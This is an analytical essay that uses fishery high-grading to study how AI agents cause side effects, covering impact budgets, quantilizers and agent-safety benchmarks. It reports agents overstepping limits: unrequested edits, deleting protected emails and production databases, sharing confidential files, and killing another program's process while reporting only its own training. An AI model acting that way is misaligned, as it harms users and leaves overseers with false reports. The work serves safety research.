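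*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes that a trusted system keep one account for all the AI agents working for a client. The system charges the account for the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo an action, and blocks any action that would overdraw it. In a controlled study, when actions were checked one at a time, groups of agents exceeded the client's risk limit by a factor of up to 48. The shared budget kept every correctly charged run within the limit. Mohammadi considers setting the charges the main unsolved problem, partly because the harms are varied and correlated, and whoever declares them may be dishonest.

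Under the g/m rule, errors in the charges don't average out, because the agent seeks out the units for which the designer charges too little. Suppose the designer charges 3 for a large fish that is really worth 6. Large fish then yield about 1.7 per unit of budget and small fish yield 1, so the boat uses its whole budget on large fish. A budget of 60 covers all 20 of them, and the real loss is 120.

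### Separate caps and no-take areas

A designer who doesn't know the units' exact values may still be able to sort them into kinds and cap each kind separately. With caps of eight small fish and two large ones, the boat can destroy a value of at most 20. The designer has to recognize each kind and decide how much of it people can safely lose. The same problem remains within each kind, because if the large fish differ in size, the boat will fill its cap of two with the biggest.

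Separate caps are also hard to apply when one action affects several units. *Quota Flexibility in Multi species Fisheries* (2025) attributes discarding to a very small quota for one species alongside a much larger one for species that boats catch with it. When the small quota runs out, crews can either stop fishing or throw the excess away. An AI agent whose command affects both log files and customer records could face a similar choice, and might look for a way to change the customer records without the change counting against the cap. Preventing this requires monitoring. Singh and Weninger (2014) say that tradable limits on unwanted catch require observation at sea, but most fisheries don't have it because observers are expensive.

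No-take areas are simpler to enforce. For software agents, *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) analyses a rule that lets each agent directly change only the files its current task requires, while a reviewer has to approve any other change. The paper proves that the rule prevents harmful changes to other people's work if approved changes and changes within the task are safe. The designer needs to know what the task requires, but not what the protected files are worth. However, the rule also forbids harmless help. The paper describes a looser version that allows outside changes if they pass a safety check, but the check would have to catch every harmful change.

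Neither version protects a valuable file that the task does require. Krakovna and colleagues object more generally that hard constraints suit cases where we know exactly what an agent must avoid. For example, a rule against all irreversible changes would stop a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

A no-take area may also do little in the short run if the agent can find enough valuable units elsewhere. Suppose managers close half of the fishing ground, and the closed half contains 40 small fish and 10 large ones. A boat with a budget of 10 fish takes the 10 large ones outside, and the loss is still 60. The closure starts to help on the next trip, when the only large fish left are inside it.

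### When the agent is unsure of the values

An agent that doesn't know the right charges could estimate them, but charging the expected value may not protect much. Suppose a skipper with a value budget thinks there is a 70% chance that a large fish is worth 6 and a 30% chance that it is worth 1. The expected value is 4.5, which is less than the yield of 5, so the skipper still takes the large fish first. The skipper would switch to small fish only if more than 80% confident that the large ones were worth 6.

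*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) adjusts the agent's gain instead, by reducing the influence of rewards that are likely to be wrong. If every fish counts as 1, the discount on large fish would have to exceed 80% before the boat preferred small ones. The method also depends on the agent recognizing where its objective may be wrong, so an agent confident that eggs don't matter won't apply a discount.

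Another option is to use the highest plausible value, 6, which protects the large fish at once. But almost anything might be very valuable, and an agent that assumes so would do very little. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer. That directs people's attention to the cases with the largest measured impact, but if the measure records the same small impact for every fish, the agent would never ask about the best breeders.

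### Limiting the optimization itself

The remaining approach leaves the measure alone and limits how hard the agent searches for the best option. A *quantilizer* ranks possible actions by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the AI safety institute MIRI, developed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents. She showed that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of following the base distribution.

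A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of actions makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is in the base distribution of human actions. If people would do something disastrous one time in a million, the quantilizer will do it at most one time in 10,000. The designer only needs to know that the base distribution is safe enough, not which action is disastrous or how bad it would be.

The guarantee is much weaker against losses that are common and moderate. Suppose the base distribution picks one of the 100 fish at random, for an average loss of 2. The top 20% by yield are the 20 large fish, so a quantilizer with q = 0.2 picks only large fish, and the average loss rises to 6, well within the guaranteed limit of 10. With q = 0.5, the average loss is 3, but the average yield drops from 5 to 2.6.

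Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.2, a particular sequence of ten actions can become almost 10 million times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. In all three, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents that fully optimized the flawed objective. One quantilizer also did substantially better than imitation of human players at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

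Marklund and colleagues also favour limiting optimization. They prove that, under mild conditions, some combination of a proxy and a limited amount of optimization does better than acting without any information, however little the designer has said about what people want. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof shows that a good combination exists but not how to find it, and limiting an agent's capabilities also limits how much good it can do.

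Limited optimization can still produce very bad results if the flaw in the objective is close to ordinary behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which the base behaviour earns a true reward of about 0.31. One limited form of optimization raises the true reward to 0.60 with one proxy. With another proxy, it lowers the true reward to about 0.04, even though the proxy's own score reaches 0.87. The same problem arises in fishing if a designer builds the base distribution from the records of crews who already high-grade, because the agent will treat high-grading as normal.

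## What do current AI agents damage, and is it the most valuable part?

The fishing examples show how an optimizer, with or without an impact limit, could take the best units first. To find out whether AI agents do this, we need to know what they damage, what they leave alone, and how much people value both. Researchers measured the damage many times in 2025 and 2026, but seldom recorded how much people valued the things that were damaged or left alone.

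### Unrequested changes in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed in advance every change the user had authorized, so a program could compare the list with the agent's actions. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply but also added an unrequested comment to a related support ticket.

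Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. They met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorized change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and had little to do with how capable the model was. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often, but their rates were 7.5% and 23.9%.

Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when the records were linked to others, such as a meeting in a recurring series or a customer's email with a matching ticket. The researchers call this only an association, and their figures suggest that it may come from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. It therefore may not show that agents damage valuable things more often, even if linked records are more valuable because other records depend on them.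 The table separates the ambiguous requests from the clear ones. The last column is calculated from the published rates and the number of tasks of each kind.

| Records involved | All requests | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a series or thread | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Spread across several tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |
| Within reach of outside recipients | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
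| Isolated | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |

When the request was clear, agents were no more likely to overstep with linked records than with isolated ones. The whole difference between linked and isolated records comes from ambiguous requests, where agents guessed instead of asking. The size of that difference is uncertain because the ambiguous tasks are variations on only 11 templates.

SABench also can't show whether agents do more harm to valuable records than to others, because it measures whether a change was authorized, not how serious it was. A needless comment and a cancelled series of meetings each count as a breach. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes had effects that someone outside the organization could see, but those effects could range from a redundant email to a leaked contract.

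### Protected emails and confidential files

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) came closer to measuring value. It tested agents on 44 tasks in simulated versions of Slack, Gmail and three other Google services. On the 24 tasks that tested safety, an agent got a negative score if it did something harmful and irreversible, such as deleting a protected email or forwarding confidential data. Given instructions for the services and a set of safety rules, agents completed 39–64% of the ordinary tasks and did something unsafe in 7–33% of runs on the safety tasks. Without this help, on the one agent framework that the researchers used with all six models, agents completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks. They acted unsafely in at most 4% of safety runs, mainly because they could do so little.

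A "protected" label is a simple measure of value that someone assigns before the agent starts. To estimate the take-value covariance, we would need to compare how often agents delete protected emails with how often they delete equally accessible unprotected ones. The rate of unsafe runs doesn't provide this comparison. Li and colleagues also designed the safety tasks to elicit violations, and they note that rates on more natural tasks could differ.

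Some of the harm came from agents not looking at what they were handling. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used a single command to share confidential contracts and non-disclosure agreements. It did this in all ten runs in which it had instructions for the services. Sharing a whole folder exposes every file in it, whatever its value, so the covariance between value and exposure within that folder is zero.

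### Whatever is in the way

In other tests, agents damage things because it helps them finish the task, like the robot that knocks over a vase in its path. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 coding tasks. In one, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and does not add the same text twice if run again. The agent's script avoids duplicates by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to change.

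On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but in 58% of all runs they completed the task and also caused the harm the researchers were testing for. The 58% figure doesn't measure how often agents do harm in everyday use, because the researchers searched for small changes to ordinary tasks that would lead weaker models to do harm, then kept the 150 cases that scored best for quality.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the worry that AI systems will compete with people for resources. In each of 268 cases, an agent needed a resource that another program or person was already using, such as memory on a graphics processor or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the existing task failed. GPT-5.5, for example, shut down a program that was serving another AI model, started its own training job on the freed processor, and reported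 only that training was running.

How often agents displaced the existing task depended heavily on the type of conflict. They did so in about 54% of runs when they could break a lock or overwrite shared data, but in only 14% when the two tasks could share the resource and run more slowly. Instructing agents to avoid affecting existing processes reduced the overall rate by only about six percentage points.

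This is good evidence that current agents will take computing resources from others when a task requires it, at least when nothing prevents them. It supports part of the argument from instrumental convergence without assuming that agents have long-term goals. But Xie and colleagues compared types of conflict and did not vary the value of the tasks that agents displaced. An agent that shuts down whatever is using the processor may be as likely to shut down a hospital's booking system as a forgotten test.

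### What incident reports leave out

The best-known incidents look much more like evidence that agents destroy what matters most. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent at PocketOS was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it deleted the company's production database and backups. The loss disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the company's system. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* mentions a similar case, in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

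The same paper confirmed 547 safety failures in users' reports on GitHub and rated 326 of them high or critical. People are much more likely to report a serious loss than a trivial one, so again this doesn't mean that agents mostly damage valuable things.

This bias could be strong. Suppose agents have access to 10,000 ordinary files and 100 valuable ones, and delete 10% of each. The take is the same for both, so the covariance is zero. If owners report 1% of the ordinary files they lose and 80% of the valuable ones, they will report 10 ordinary files and 8 valuable ones. Valuable files would then make up 44% of the reported losses, although they are only about 1% of all files.

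People rarely hear about losses like the virtual machine that GPT-5 deleted. *TheMCPCompany* mentions the deletion in one sentence, as an example of the risks of giving agents full access to cloud services. The researchers built their tasks from the cheapest resources available, so the machine was probably worth very little. In a real company, its owner might have replaced it without telling anyone.

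Incident reports still show what can happen. In the PocketOS case, one agent destroyed both a database and its backups. A backup is worth much more once the original is gone, just as an old herring that knows the migration route is worth more when few others do. A covariance calculated from each item's value before the incident would understate such a loss.

### Do agents take more care when more is at stake?

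Ji and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to a direct test. They wrote 69 software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, and 32 versions of the instructions for each. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across all versions of a task. Some versions placed the action in a contained setting, and others placed it on a shared or production system where a mistake would affect other people and be irreversible.

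The stakes had almost no effect. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the stakes were low and 64.0% when they were high. When they acted, they changed the wrong object in 37.3% of low-stakes runs and 37.6% of high-stakes runs. How clearly the instructions identified the target mattered far more. As the instructions became vaguer, the share of actions that affected a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%.

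If agents make the same mistakes whatever the stakes, the covariance between take and value is about zero. That is better than a positive covariance, but not very reassuring. If a company has one production database worth 1,000 times as much as its one test database, and an agent is equally likely to delete either, the production database accounts for more than 99% of the expected loss.

The evidence for zero covariance is limited because only the wording changed, and an agent might behave differently if it inspected a real production system. The models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex 5.1 mini, were also fairly small.

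Another comparison in the same study points towards a positive covariance. On tasks that change a single object, such as a branch or a build file, agents went beyond the authorized scope in 14–38% of runs across task types. On tasks involving live deployment or infrastructure, they did so in 60% and 77% of runs. Ji and colleagues explain that these tasks run through shared controls, so even a change meant for one target can affect many others. These controls are valuable because many things depend on them, which may also make them easier to damage by accident. But the tasks differ in other ways too, so this is much weaker evidence than the comparison in which only the instructions changed.

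### Language models that share a lake

Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated fisheries. In GovSim (2024), the most widely used simulation, agents discuss how much to catch and then each choose a catch. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses, five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish for 12 months. The fish they leave double each month, up to 100 tonnes, so the agents can take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If they each try to take 12, the lake will hold 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and they will empty it in the third.

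Whether the stock survives depends on the model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 managed the lake about as sustainably as GPT-4-turbo, while GPT-4o-mini failed. GPT-4o-mini did pass a version in which the agents had to remove harmful rubbish instead of limiting their catch. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's agents would do.

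Later simulations make the social problem harder. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, and an agent that runs short and has no savings drops out permanently. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrinks from 100 to 56. The lake can then supply only 28 units per round, while five agents need 35. The group has to bring in resources from elsewhere, reduce its needs or lose members. In the fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report one another, see a list of banned agents, and get a warning when the stock is low.

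In all these simulations, however, the stock is a single number, so no fish is larger than another or lays more eggs. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists GovSim's standard measures as survival time, survival rate, total catch, inequality between agents and overuse. The simulations can test the decline claim, that a group of AI agents depletes a shared stock, but not the within-feature claim, because every unit has the same value and the covariance is therefore always zero.

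This would be easy to change. The lake could hold 80 small fish and 20 large ones, and regrowth could depend on the eggs they lay. Two groups could then catch the same number of fish but leave stocks that regrow at very different rates, and researchers could see whether agents notice the difference.

### The missing test

None of these studies estimates the covariance between what agents take and what people value. An experiment that did would need four things:

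- **Values set in advance.** The owner scores every object before the agent starts. If people assign values afterwards, knowing what they lost may influence them.
- **Equal access.** Every object requires the same permissions and the same number of steps. Researchers also reassign the values at random between runs, so that details such as file names don't bias the result.
- **A task that requires some loss.** If agents rarely damage anything, there is too little to compare.
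- **Runs with and without an impact limit.** Everything else stays the same.

Suppose an agent has to free 20 gigabytes on a full disk that holds 100 one-gigabyte files, 80 worth 1 and 20 worth 6. An agent that ignores value will delete four of the valuable files on average. If an agent chooses each file independently, about 20 runs would usually be enough to detect that it deletes an average of five valuable files instead of four. An agent that deletes whole folders at once would need many more runs, because each run contains fewer independent choices.

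The agent also needs a way to find out which files matter, such as reading them. Otherwise the experiment would show only whether it picks files at random. Running the experiment with and without this information would show whether agents use it when they have it.

When all the files are equally accessible and the same size, the experiment tests whether agents respond to value itself. But fisheries usually remove the best fish first because those fish are large or easy to catch, not because anyone wants their eggs. A second version of the experiment should therefore link value to size or ease of access, for example by making the valuable files three gigabytes each. The table shows some possible results when the agent again has to free 20 gigabytes.

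| Agent | Ordinary files deleted | Valuable files deleted | Value lost | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, spares valuable files | 20 | 0 | 20 | −0.20 |
| No limit, ignores value and size | 11 | 3 | 29 | 0.01 |
| May delete at most ten files | 5 | 5 | 35 | 0.15 |

The last row shows the best that even a careful agent could do if it had to complete the task within that limit. The limit reduces the number of deleted files but increases the loss, so a researcher who counted only files would conclude that the limit worked.

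A trial in SABench suggests how real limits might change the mix of damage. The researchers told three models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organization or changing an item the user hadn't named. Unauthorized changes fell by 52–71%, but the share of goals the agents met also fell, by 13–17 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the share of runs with changes visible to outsiders fell from 12.2% to zero, while the share with only other unauthorized changes barely moved, from 6.1% to 5.2%. Kimi K2.5 showed a similar pattern, but in Qwen 3.5 Plus both kinds fell substantially. A limit may mainly protect the things it mentions, which helps if those are the most valuable ones.

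Researchers could run much of this test by adapting existing benchmarks. In ClashBench, they could describe the same running program as a hospital's booking system in some runs and as an abandoned test in others. Existing severity scores would not substitute for these labels. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), for example, grades an action by whether it can be undone, whether it affects other people, and whether it gives anyone new access. Actions on two files in the same folder could get the same grade even if one file is a duplicate and the other is the only copy of a year's work.

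The results would also help designers choose a remedy. If the covariance is positive when valuable files are larger or easier to reach, but near zero when size and access are equal, then agents are responding to size and access, and designers could reduce the harm by moving valuable files out of reach. If it stays positive when size and access are equal, agents are responding to something else about the valuable files, and designers would need to find out what.
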